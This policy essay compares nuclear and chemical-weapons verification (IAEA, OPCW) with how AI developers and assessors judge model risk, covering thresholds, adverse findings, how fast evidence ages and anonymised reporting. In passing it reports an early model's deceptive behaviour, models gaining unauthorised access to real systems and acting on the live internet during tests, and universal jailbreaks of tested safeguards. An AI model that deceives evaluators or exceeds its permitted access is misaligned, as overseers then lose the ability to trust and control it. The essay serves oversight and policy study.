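The IAEA's analysts know what a hidden weapons programme needs, which gives them a large advantage over AI evaluators. Someone has to obtain uranium, convert it into a suitable chemical form, and then either enrich it or irradiate it in a reactor and separate the plutonium. Each step requires particular equipment and tends to leave characteristic traces, so the analysts can list the possible routes to a bomb and look for evidence of each. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a general-purpose model could cause a catastrophe. Evaluators can work through the steps of a known kind of cyberattack, but they can't be confident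 that they have thought of every kind.

### What the accounts missed in Iraq

The IAEA adopted this less certain method because its more exact one had missed Iraq's weapons programme. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 1972. In the 1980s inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year. They checked the fuel for Iraq's research reactors and accounted for all of it.

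Meanwhile Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium. Its main method was electromagnetic separation, a slow, electricity-intensive technique that the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had no routine reason to enter. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider access, and they uncovered the programme within months. The Board found Iraq in breach of its agreement that July.

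The accounts of Iraq's declared fuel were accurate at least until it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Iraq then began a crash programme to extract enough highly enriched uranium from that fuel for a single bomb, but the Gulf War interrupted the work. Material accountancy is meant to detect such diversion, but with inspections six months apart, it might have done so too late.

Precise accounting of declared fuel had been of little use when the danger was in a neighboring building. In 1992 the Board affirmed that the agency had to check whether a state's declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it approved the model Additional Protocol to help inspectors do so. The agency still counts material, but the count is now one of several inputs.

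### The dispute over the state-level concept

Once the agency relied on judgment, some governments worried about whose judgment it was. Inspectors had applied the same criteria to every facility of a given type, so a reactor in Canada got much the same inspections as a similar one in a country that worried the agency more. States with large nuclear industries also took up much of the inspectors' time. Under the state-level concept, the agency instead plans inspections around the routes each state could plausibly take to a bomb.

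The dispute peaked in 2012, when Russia and several other members demanded an explanation. They feared that analysts would treat a government's foreign policy as evidence against it, and that hostile intelligence services would supply false information. Some also suspected that the Secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, was giving itself powers that states had never agreed to.

The Secretariat replied with a paper in 2013 and a much longer one in 2014. It wrote that the concept created no new obligations, that inspectors would use only the access existing agreements gave them, and that material accountancy would remain central. It also wrote that staff would review information from other governments critically and raise any inconsistency with the state concerned.

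It also limited the characteristics that could influence how it treated a state to six "state-specific factors":

- the state's safeguards agreement and the latest conclusion about it
- its nuclear facilities and related technical abilities
- the competence of its national system for nuclear accounting
- the agency's ability to use certain measures there, such as remote monitoring
- the state's cooperation with the agency
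- the agency's past experience in the state

This answer was reasonable but incomplete. Analysts can check most of the factors against records, and the factors don't include alliances or ideology. But cooperation is more a matter of opinion, and the list doesn't specify how much weight each factor gets. A government also can't compare its own confidential evaluation with a neighbour's to see whether the agency treated both alike. The Board took note of the 2014 paper, and the agency has since kept revising its procedures to make evaluations more consistent. The European Union supported the concept again in June 2026 and added that it looked forward to further information.

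AI developers would probably object in the same way if an assessor examined one company more closely than another. The assessor could publish its reasons for closer scrutiny in advance, as the IAEA did with its six factors. But its critics could still dispute what the evaluation is supposed to rule out, which the IAEA's critics mostly accept.

### Who decides what counts as dangerous

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement has promised not to divert any nuclear material to weapons. Governments argue about whether the evidence shows a breach, but they don't have to decide each year how much diversion is acceptable.

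Frontier developers mostly write their own thresholds. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives "meaningful" help to a novice trying to make a known threat. Anthropic's threshold at the time referred to models that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. Two careful experts could disagree about whether the same test results showed meaningful or significant help. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

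A company that sets a threshold, tests its own model and decides whether the model has crossed it is in a very different position from a state under safeguards. Hardly any such thresholds existed in 2023, and the developers may well have chosen sensible levels.

Lawmakers have so far only partly settled which AI risks are unacceptable. California's SB 53 covers risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under the law without posing a severe one under the company's framework. The California law doesn't specify what probability of such an incident is acceptable. The EU Code of Practice asks each signatory to define its own criteria for accepting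 a risk and to justify them to the AI Office.

Regulators in some other industries have agreed on numerical limits for risk. Aviation authorities expect a failure that would destroy a large airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flying hours. They could set that figure because engineers had decades of data on how parts fail, and because most people agree on what a plane crash is. The worst AI risks have no comparable data or agreed definition. Even if everyone agreed on an acceptable probability, nobody could yet show convincingly that a model met it.

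### What would make each finding false

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that misaligned actions by its model Claude Opus 4 would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk "very low, but not completely negligible". That conclusion is much harder to prove wrong than the IAEA's flat statement that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, even though it may look more cautious.

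A single discovery can refute the IAEA's broader conclusion. If inspectors found that a state had been making weapons material in a hidden plant during the year it covered, the conclusion would have been false, even if the agency had good reasons for it.

A catastrophe would not refute Anthropic's finding in the same way, since events with a very low probability do sometimes happen. Years without one would not confirm it either. If "very low" means a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe for each model, the chance that 50 models cause none is about 95%. If the true figure were 1 in 100, that chance would still be about 61%. A clean record would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower figure. Without a number, readers can't do this calculation, and a risk that one person calls "very low" may be unacceptable to another.

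Outsiders can still test the reasons behind the judgment. Anthropic argued, among other things, that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals and lacked the ability to carry out complex sabotage undetected. If someone showed that either claim was wrong, Anthropic would have to revise its conclusion or find new support for it. A finding of low risk therefore needs its supporting claims published with it much more than a finding of compliance does. The IAEA can publish one standard sentence about a state because readers know what would contradict it.

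Readers have to pay close attention to the wording of the agency's conclusions. For 2019, for instance, it concluded that Syria's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. As far as anyone knows, this was true, but Syria had also hidden tonnes of uranium that it had never declared.

### Syria and the consequences of an adverse finding

In 2007 Israel bombed a building at Deir al-Zor in eastern Syria. Syria cleared the ruins and insisted that it had been an ordinary military building. IAEA inspectors visited once, in 2008, and found uranium particles that Syria could not convincingly explain. In May 2011 the agency told its Board that the building had "very likely" been a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. This was also a judgment of probability, since no inspector had seen the building before it was destroyed.

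The agency's statute sets out what follows such a finding. The Director General reports to the Board, which decides whether the state is in non-compliance. If it is, the Board calls on the state to put things right and reports it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The Board can also cut off technical assistance and recommend suspending the state's privileges as a member, though suspension needs a two-thirds majority in the General Conference, where all the agency's members vote. In June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, and reported it to the UN. Russia and China had voted against the finding, and the Security Council took no action.

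The case stayed open, however. Inspectors took samples in 2024 at three places connected with the bombed site. At one of them they found many particles of processed natural uranium, according to the Arms Control Association (2025). President Bashar al-Assad, whose government had broken Syria's obligations, fell from power that December. Those obligations still bound Syria, and in June 2025 his successor, Ahmad al-Sharaa, agreed to give the agency unrestricted access.

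On 17 July 2026 Syria wrote to the IAEA about a site that inspectors had not known of, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*. Inspectors went there in August and confirmed about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods (Al-Monitor, 2026). At Deir al-Zor they saw newly uncovered cooling equipment of the kind a reactor needs. Syria then submitted the missing accounts and design information, and the agency placed the uranium under safeguards. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) adds that Syria once had a plant for making the reactor's fuel, and urges it to accept an Additional Protocol.

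The Board resolved on 9 September 2026 that Syria was no longer in non-compliance. No member objected, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe* reports that delegates could be heard applauding.

So the 2011 judgment was right, but it took 15 years and a change of government to settle the matter. The referral doesn't seem to have forced Assad to do anything. But because the Board had named a breach and the state responsible for it, a later government that wanted better relations with the world knew what it had to do to clear Syria's record.

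The OPCW has its own procedure for adverse findings, which it has also applied to Syria. In April 2020 an OPCW team reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved, but Syria did not do so. In April 2021 the member states voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote in the organisation's governing bodies, stand for election to the Council or hold office. They had never done this to a member before. The suspension was to last until the Director-General reported that Syria had taken the required steps.

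Governments don't always apply these rules evenly. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers and had earlier separated a little plutonium, without telling the IAEA. The agency's Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance or refer the case to the Security Council. South Korea had cooperated and the quantities were far too small for a weapon, so the leniency is defensible. South Korea's alliance with the United States probably also helped.

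### What an adverse finding about an AI model triggers

In AI, most of the consequences depend on the developer's own policy. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections against the theft of Claude Opus 4's weights and the model's misuse for making weapons. The company had not established that the model crossed the threshold requiring these protections, but could no longer rule it out. This was more cautious than anything the IAEA can require of a state, since the agency needs some indication of a problem before it calls for special measures. But Anthropic had made the rule itself, and nobody could have forced it to act if it had read the evidence differently.

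An outside evaluator's bad finding has no more force. When Apollo Research tested an early version of the same model, it found so much deceptive behaviour that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. Anthropic published the advice, wrote that further training had largely fixed the problem, and released a later version. Anthropic may have been right about the fix, but no board existed to hear both sides, and nobody outside the company had the authority to decide whether the matter was closed, as the IAEA's Board had in Syria's case.

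A model can be dangerous even when its developer has done nothing wrong. A developer that discovers an alarming ability and reports it honestly has kept its promises, and punishing it for the report would be perverse. Regulators need a response aimed at the model, such as delaying its release or restricting who can use it. California's law offers little of this kind. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of the reporting rules or of a developer's own published framework, but the law gives it no power to block the release of a model it considers too dangerous.

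The EU AI Act does provide for such a response. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, and the Commission can then evaluate the model. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, and where necessary to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The Act doesn't define how serious or how well substantiated the concern has to be, so the Commission will have to decide that case by case, probably over the developer's objections.

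## Keeping findings current: inspection calendars and model releases

The IAEA's Board discussed the findings for 2025 in June 2026, five months after that year ended. Nuclear safeguards can tolerate this delay because inspections follow a much faster schedule than the published report, and most nuclear material stays as it was when inspectors measured it. In five months, an AI developer may release several models and change how people use the old ones.

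### Why inspectors come every month, quarter or year

The IAEA bases its inspection intervals on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. Inspectors aim to detect a diversion within roughly that time, so that governments can act before the bomb exists. The IAEA (2022) gives these estimates and goals in its safeguards glossary:

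| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| Pure compounds of these, such as plutonium oxide | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The differences come from physics and chemistry. A state with plutonium metal only needs to cast and machine it. The plutonium in spent fuel is mixed with intensely radioactive waste, so the state must first separate it behind heavy shielding. A state with low-enriched uranium can't make a bomb from it without enriching it further.

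The match is loose, since a month is three or four times as long as a state would need if it started with metal. But the estimates assume a well-prepared state. Under the IAEA's definition, given in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the state already has all the necessary plants, has tested its methods with substitute materials, and has built the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. The agency may accept longer intervals where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities, because a state with no hidden reprocessing plant could do little with stolen spent fuel in three months.

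The IAEA now applies the same reasoning to whole countries. In its 2025 report on strengthening safeguards, the agency sorts each state's possible routes to a bomb by whether they would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. Inspections are more frequent for shorter routes and more sensitive materials. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia and the United States, helped the agency agree on standard times for processing a bomb's worth of material in a hypothetical secret plant.

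### How an old measurement stays good

Inspectors couldn't remeasure everything each month, and mostly they don't need to. For example, they measure spent fuel once, when it goes into a storage cask, and on later visits they can check the seal on the lid instead.

For material that is hard to remeasure, the IAEA can use two devices that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, such as a seal and a camera. If each failed 1% of the time and the failures were independent, both would fail once in 10,000 times. In the year to June 2025 the IAEA approved such a system for a dry fuel store in Brazil. It also approved routine remote data transmission at reactors in the United Arab Emirates, which lets staff monitor the equipment between visits.

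Inspectors compare each plant with the drawings the state submitted, during construction and repeatedly afterwards, to find new pipes, doors or equipment. A seal on the front door is no use if the building has a back door they don't know about. Hiroshima for Peace counts 676 of these design checks between July 2021 and June 2022, alongside 2,262 inspections.

These methods can keep a finding current for years, but only while someone keeps checking. When the IAEA lost continuity of knowledge in Iran, it could no longer vouch for its old figures.

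### The Novichok amendment

The chemical regime's lists change far more slowly. On 4 March 2018, the former Russian double agent Sergei Skripal and his daughter were poisoned in Salisbury, England, and barely survived. According to ChemistryViews, the British government identified the poison as A-234, a Novichok nerve agent, and blamed Russia. The Soviet Union had developed the Novichok agents during the Cold War, but none of the Convention's three schedules included them.

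Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding them to Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled list. Russia objected at first but changed its position after other states accepted its proposal to list further chemicals (Arms Control Association, *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, 2019). The amendment also added some carbamates, a different class of nerve agent that the United States had researched but never made into weapons.

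The member states approved the changes on 27 November 2019. The OPCW (2020) explains that the Director-General notified governments on 10 December, and that the changes took effect 180 days later, on 7 June 2020. That was 27 months after the attack, and the first time states had expanded the Convention's lists. Governments used the waiting period to change their own rules. Australia's safeguards office consulted industry and found that nobody in Australia made or used the newly listed chemicals, according to ASNO's *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*.

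Using Novichoks as weapons was already illegal before they were listed. The Convention bans the intentional use of any chemical to harm people or animals through its toxicity, as the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* points out, and the schedules exist to support verification. The Salisbury attack therefore violated the ban even though A-234 was not yet on a schedule. Listing it added declaration and inspection requirements, which Costanzi Research describes as particularly stringent for Schedule 1. Before June 2020, a laboratory making small amounts of Novichok for defensive research did not have to meet these requirements.

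A broad ban can cover chemicals missing from an outdated list because it depends on how someone intends to use them. Lawmakers could similarly ban the use of AI for certain attacks, and the ban would cover new models as soon as they were released. But a risk assessment is meant to judge how much easier a model makes those attacks, and the ban wouldn't help with that.

### Nine models in six months

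On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed on 19 February and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 5 March. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, for selected organisations only, then released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May and Claude Fable 5 in June. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported that by 22 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download. *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (Forlini, 2026) reported that model's release on 24 July.

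That makes nine models from four developers in less than six months, and the list is far from complete. Not every release changes the risk. Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) that Opus 4.8 did not advance the company's capability frontier, because Anthropic already had a more capable model.

New tools or more computing time for each answer can also make a model more dangerous without a new release. The United Nations panel counts this extra computing time as one cause of recent progress. Customers can sometimes also train a model further on their own data.

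Longer use may also bring out behaviour that short tests miss. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* lists long-term goals, repeated interactions, conflicting instructions and access to tools as conditions where this can happen.

The model that is most important to assess may never be released. In August Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it does not plan to release. Model 2 is somewhat more capable overall than Mythos 5, the company's strongest released model at the time. If Anthropic gave such a model more of the company's research to do, the risk could rise while its public products stayed the same.

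Safeguards can change too. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the August report disclosed that contractors exchanged 133 million messages with Anthropic's models over eleven months while the filters against biological weapons were off. A finding that relied on those filters would have been wrong no matter how well the evaluators had tested the models.

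### How quickly evidence about AI ages

The United Nations panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of software tasks. If the doubling time is *T* months, evidence that is *a* months old understates the current task length by a factor of roughly 2^(*a*/*T*).

The evidence in an annual report is typically about eleven months old when the report comes out. If inspectors gather evidence evenly through 2025, its average date is about 1 July, eleven months before a Board meeting in early June 2026. Readers then rely on the report until the next one appears a year later, when the evidence is about 23 months old.

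| Age of the evidence | Understatement if task length doubles every 7 months | Understatement if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 11 months | 3.0 times | 6.7 times |
| 23 months | 9.8 times | 54 times |

Suppose an annual report used year-old evidence to find that the best models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person four hours. On the day it came out, the true figure would be between 12 and 27 hours. If the evidence were three months old, the true figure would be between five and seven hours.

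This calculation applies to findings about what leading systems can do. A finding about one model doesn't go out of date in the same way if the model, its tools and its users stay the same. Task length doesn't measure danger, and the trend could slow down or speed up.

The formula can also set an expiry date. If readers will accept a figure that is too low by a factor of *f*, the evidence lasts for T × log₂(f) months. That is one doubling time, or four to seven months, for a factor of two, and 2.3 to 4.1 months for a factor of 1.5.

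Nuclear inspectors know roughly how long a state would need to make a weapon after taking the material, so they can base their inspection intervals on that time. There may be no such delay for AI, because someone could misuse a new model the day it is released. Even a monthly report could come too late unless evaluators had finished before the release.

### Reporting on a company instead of a model

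One response to frequent releases is to assess the company at intervals. Since February, Anthropic has published risk reports on its models as a group, in addition to its system cards. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models in public use on a stated date, as well as any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

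A risk report has a clear advantage over separate system cards because it can cover the company's security, monitoring and internal use of AI, which affect every model. It must also describe how the safeguards have changed since the previous report and review the decisions made in that period to use powerful models internally.

But the rules can change between reports. Anthropic (2026) lists versions 3.0 to 3.3 of the policy between 24 February and 26 May, and version 3.4 followed in July. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for helping to make new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic published each change, but a reader comparing two reports has to check whether the company applied the same test in both.

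### What the August report's cut-off left out

The policy allows at most 30 days between the coverage date and publication. Anthropic used all 30 for its second report, which has a coverage date of 15 July and came out on 14 August. The report therefore did not cover Claude Opus 5, although people had been using the model for three weeks when it was published.

Two sets of incidents also became public in those 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases during tests. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

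Anthropic considered these events even though they came to light after the cut-off. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". But *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the records of the British incident when it published the report. The policy states that reports may be incomplete about anything after the coverage date.

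The earliest of the three cases shows another limit of cut-off dates, which let readers work out how old the evidence is but not how much the developer has yet to notice. The incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) that draws on the company's own account. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The incident fell well within the period the report covers, but Anthropic had not found it by the coverage date.

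The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report also retroactively changed a February rating from "very low" to "low". This is embarrassing for Anthropic, but if the earlier finding had been undated and unrated, readers would have had nothing to compare with the new information.

### Conditions that reopen a finding

Anthropic's policy also requires updates between reports. The company must publish a new analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. If it judges that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it must publish within 30 days of that judgment. Anthropic issued a risk update with Mythos Preview on 7 April, six weeks after the February report. It rated the overall risk very low, but higher than for earlier models.

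This resembles a seal in that a particular change ends reliance on the old finding. But an inspector can see that a seal is broken, whereas the developer must judge whether a model is "significantly more capable". The 30 days for an internal model start only when Anthropic decides the model qualifies. Most changes to safeguards can also wait for the next regular report.

Developers could choose conditions that are easier to check. A finding might lapse if the developer gives the model a new kind of tool, raises the computing time allowed for each answer above a stated limit, or switches off a safeguard the finding relied on. Anthropic's policy includes one fairly concrete condition of this kind, under which any internal model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research counts as posing greater risks.

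An evaluator could also record a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If a later fingerprint matched, the evaluator would know the weights were the ones it had tested, much as an intact seal lets an inspector rely on an old measurement. The developer would still have to prove it was running that file, and the fingerprint wouldn't show new tools or missing filters. To detect those changes, someone would need access to the company's records between assessments.

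### What faster reporting costs

Anthropic's first policy called for tests every three months, an interval the company has since found too short. In October 2024 it disclosed that its latest round had been three days late and that the delay had given its teams time to improve their elicitation. It lengthened the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". It also admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and using the best one.

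A rushed test can therefore mislead readers as much as an old one. If rushing halves the length of the tasks that testers get a model to complete, a result from yesterday is too low by a factor of two, while a careful result from three months ago would be too low by a factor of at most 1.7.

Review before internal use is under even more time pressure. thezvi reports that the review of Model 2 before wider internal use was much shorter than the full assessment and consisted mostly of discussions among senior people. Such reviews must also rely largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. Anthropic limited the model at first to parts of the company with better controls, a sensible precaution when the evidence is thin.

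Outside reviewers need time as well. Anthropic's pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) drew mainly on evidence up to 20 August 2025. The company published it 69 days later, on 28 October, with an internal review and one by METR (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). By then Anthropic had released two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the report did not cover.

Under the current policy, a 69-day wait would break the 30-day limit. Outside reviewers now have 30 days to comment after they receive a report, so their comments may come after publication. The policy requires a full outside review only if a report both covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request one but did not for the August report.

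In its February report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The models had become too good for some of the tests, and Anthropic had turned to a survey of 16 of its own staff.

Readers have limited time too. The August report runs to 186 pages. If five developers each published a report of that length every three to six months, a regulator would have about 1,900 to 3,700 pages to read each year.

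The IAEA avoids part of this problem by separating its inspection calendar from its evaluation of each state. Inspectors may check a seal every month, while analysts take a year to reach a conclusion. An AI assessor could likewise examine a developer in depth once or twice a year and make quick checks in between for new tools, changed safeguards and wider internal use. These checks would require less expertise than a full evaluation, but the assessor would need to be able to make them without waiting for the developer to report a change.

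## Publishing the finding: why aggregation protects less when there are few developers

An assessor with an up-to-date finding still has to decide how much of it to publish and who gets to read the rest. The IAEA and the OPCW have detailed rules for this, but they also benefit from having many member states, since a sentence about 70 countries reveals little about any one of them. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so combining findings about four of them can still reveal a lot about individual firms.

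### Who may read what at the OPCW

The confidentiality policy of the OPCW (2017) has three levels of classification, which depend on how much harm a leak would do:

| Level | Harm from a leak | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Prejudicial to a state, a company or the Convention | General reports on the results of inspections |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, facility agreements |
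| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples and their analysis, process diagrams, customer lists |

Inspectors often read the most sensitive papers at the plant and leave them there, so those papers never enter the OPCW's files.

A state that gives information to the OPCW chooses the information's classification level. The classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets an end date, and the OPCW can't lower or remove it without the state's written consent. The OPCW usually also needs a state's written consent to declassify its own documents about that state.

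A document's classification level determines how carefully people must handle it, but not who may read it. OPCW staff see only what their jobs require, and a state gets 30 days' notice before another staff member gains access to its confidential information. But every member state must receive the data it needs to be sure that the others are complying, however highly classified the data are. A state may not use classification to hide a violation.

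Even after a document is declassified, the OPCW's Director-General can publish only general information that doesn't relate to a particular state, and unclassified information about a state that has agreed to its release. Requests for anything more go to the Executive Council or the conference of all the members. This is why the OPCW's public summaries mostly give totals and name few states.

If a state alleges that someone has leaked its secrets, the Director-General must investigate. A state dissatisfied with the result can take the dispute to the Confidentiality Commission, whose 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regions, serve in a personal capacity. The Director-General can discipline staff responsible for a leak and, in serious cases, lift their immunity so that a national court can try them.

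### What the IAEA's groups hide

The Board must approve the IAEA's public statement. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (IAEA, 2019), another restricted report that appeared on the arms-control law blog, includes the Statement. It gives the strongest conclusion for one group of 70 states and the weaker conclusion, about declared material only, for two groups of 59 and 45 states.

This grouping does little to hide a state's conclusion. All 70 states in the first group received the same conclusion, so anyone who knows a state's group knows its result. Governments also readily announce good results. Shimizu (2026), in *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, noted that Japan had received the broader conclusion every year since 2004.

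The grouping better hides problems that fall short of a breach. In 2018 inspectors had trouble getting visas in about a tenth of states, and about a fifth restricted which inspectors the agency could send. Several states delayed or refused access, or limited what inspectors could do, sometimes by forbidding environmental samples. At some plants, poor or biased measurements produced figures for material unaccounted for (MUF) that were too large to attribute to chance.

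The IAEA does not name these states or plants, even in the part of the report that only governments were supposed to see. The tables at the back list each state's inspections and whether its reports arrived. A diplomat could use them to find the states that reported late, but probably not the ones that refused samples.

States usually lose this anonymity only when a problem becomes serious. Iran and North Korea each have their own heading in the 2018 report. In its statement on the report for 2025, the European Union discussed difficulties in only two countries by name, Iran and Ukraine.

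### Too little information to judge the inspectors

Olli Heinonen, who once ran the IAEA's safeguards department, thinks even the restricted report has become too vague. He compared the 2000, 2010 and 2015 editions in *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (Heinonen, 2017). For 2000, the agency reported how often it had met its own inspection goals. Of 276 facilities with plutonium or highly enriched uranium, it had fully checked the required quantities at 88% and partly at another 7%. It also analysed each failure without naming the facility or country.

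By 2010 the agency gave only one figure for each type of facility. In the largest group of states, for example, it had met its objectives at 23 of the 31 fuel and conversion plants it evaluated. The 2015 edition contained no such results. It listed the numbers of inspections and the days spent on them, and included more information about costs.

Inspection counts show how busy the agency was, but not whether it did enough to support its conclusions. Heinonen accepts that some of the change came about because the agency began planning inspections around whole states, and that a missed goal is not evidence of diversion. But the agency still sets minimum goals for facilities and states, so it could report how often it meets them.

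The figures for 2000 also show how anonymity weakens in a small group. The agency had only four reprocessing plants under safeguards and missed its quantity goal at one of them, so anyone with a list of the four had a one-in-four chance of guessing which one it was.

More recently, the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a private research group in Washington, complained that the IAEA's June report on Iran "lacks sufficient information". Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, had told journalists much more about where the enriched uranium might be than he put in the report. Perhaps he was willing to speculate in an interview but not in a formal report. Still, it is odd for the public to learn more from the press than governments do from a confidential document.

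The restricted reports often don't stay confidential for long, either. Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026) quotes the same June report, from a copy Reuters had seen, on the day it went to member states.

These leaks let outsiders check the agency's wording, and people outside government can read about the refused samples only because the blog posted copies. But whoever leaks a document chooses which one to release and when. An AI assessor that sent a detailed report to dozens of governments should expect journalists to obtain it.

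### Working out one firm's score from two averages

Suppose an assessor scores four AI developers from 0 to 100 on some measure of risk and publishes only their average, which is 30. A year later one firm has left, the other three firms' scores haven't changed, and the assessor publishes a new average of 25. The four scores added up to 4 × 30 = 120 and the remaining three add up to 3 × 25 = 75, so the firm that left must have scored 45.

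Rounding helps only a little when there are four members. If the assessor rounds both averages to the nearest whole number, readers still know that the missing score is between 41.5 and 48.5. With 75 members, the same rounding could put their estimate off by as much as 74.5 points in either direction, making it useless.

The calculation also depends on the other scores staying the same. If the scores of the three remaining firms could each have changed by up to 5 points, the missing score could be anywhere from 30 to 60. Frequent model releases therefore give some protection, but they also make it harder to compare the two averages for any legitimate purpose.

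A competitor that knows it scored 45 can work out that the other three firms average 25, without waiting for anyone to leave the group. If the group had only two firms, each could calculate the other's exact score.

National statistical offices have the same problem with industries that contain few companies. Many won't publish a total based on fewer than three companies, or one that a single company dominates. They then have to withhold other totals that would let readers work out the missing one. An AI assessor with such a rule would often have nothing to publish, because only one or two developers may have a model capable enough for a finding to apply.

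Leaving out the name may not hide the identity either. Eight states have declared chemical weapons to the OPCW, which names seven of them and calls the eighth "A State Party". Forman and Kelle (2022), in *Chemical Weapons in the Asia-Pacific*, write that the eighth is widely understood to be South Korea. Journalists had reported that its army built a plant to destroy the weapons. The OPCW still withholds the name, which may help South Korea diplomatically, but hardly anyone who follows the subject doubts which state it is.

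### The UK institute's Trends Report

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is the most substantial attempt so far to publish the results of government tests of AI models without naming the companies. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), it came out on 18 December 2025 and was the institute's first public overview of two years of testing. It draws on research into more than 30 frontier systems, mainly large language models released between 2022 and October 2025.

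The public learns a good deal from it. In late 2023, for example, the best models succeeded at less than 9% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks. Two years later they averaged 50%. The institute also reports how many repetitions it ran and how it calculated its error bars. It withholds the details of its most dangerous tests and admits that it may underestimate what models can do, because developers often don't let it train the models further.

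The UK AI Security Institute describes its results as aggregated and adds, "We do not label specific models or companies". But many of its charts track the best score so far. Each best score comes from a single model, and the charts show when that model first came out.

Suppose such a chart shows a jump in late October 2024. Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October, and in November the British and American institutes published their joint test of it, naming the model and giving its results on cybersecurity tasks. A reader could compare the two publications and be fairly sure whose result caused the jump. The institute could prevent this by giving only the year, but then readers would learn less about how fast models are improving.

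Anonymity also fails when every firm gets the same result. The institute reports that it found a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting around the safeguards for many kinds of harmful requests, for every system it tested. If a developer has announced that the institute tested its safeguards, readers can tell that the institute broke them.

When results differ between systems, anonymity mostly hurts users. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. Experts needed 10 minutes to get the first to answer questions about biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. The institute also reports that the safeguards on some recent systems still fail against simple, widely known tricks. A hospital or bank choosing a model would want to know which systems these are, but the institute doesn't name them. Anonymity also denies credit to the developer that did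 better and leaves the other with little reason to catch up.

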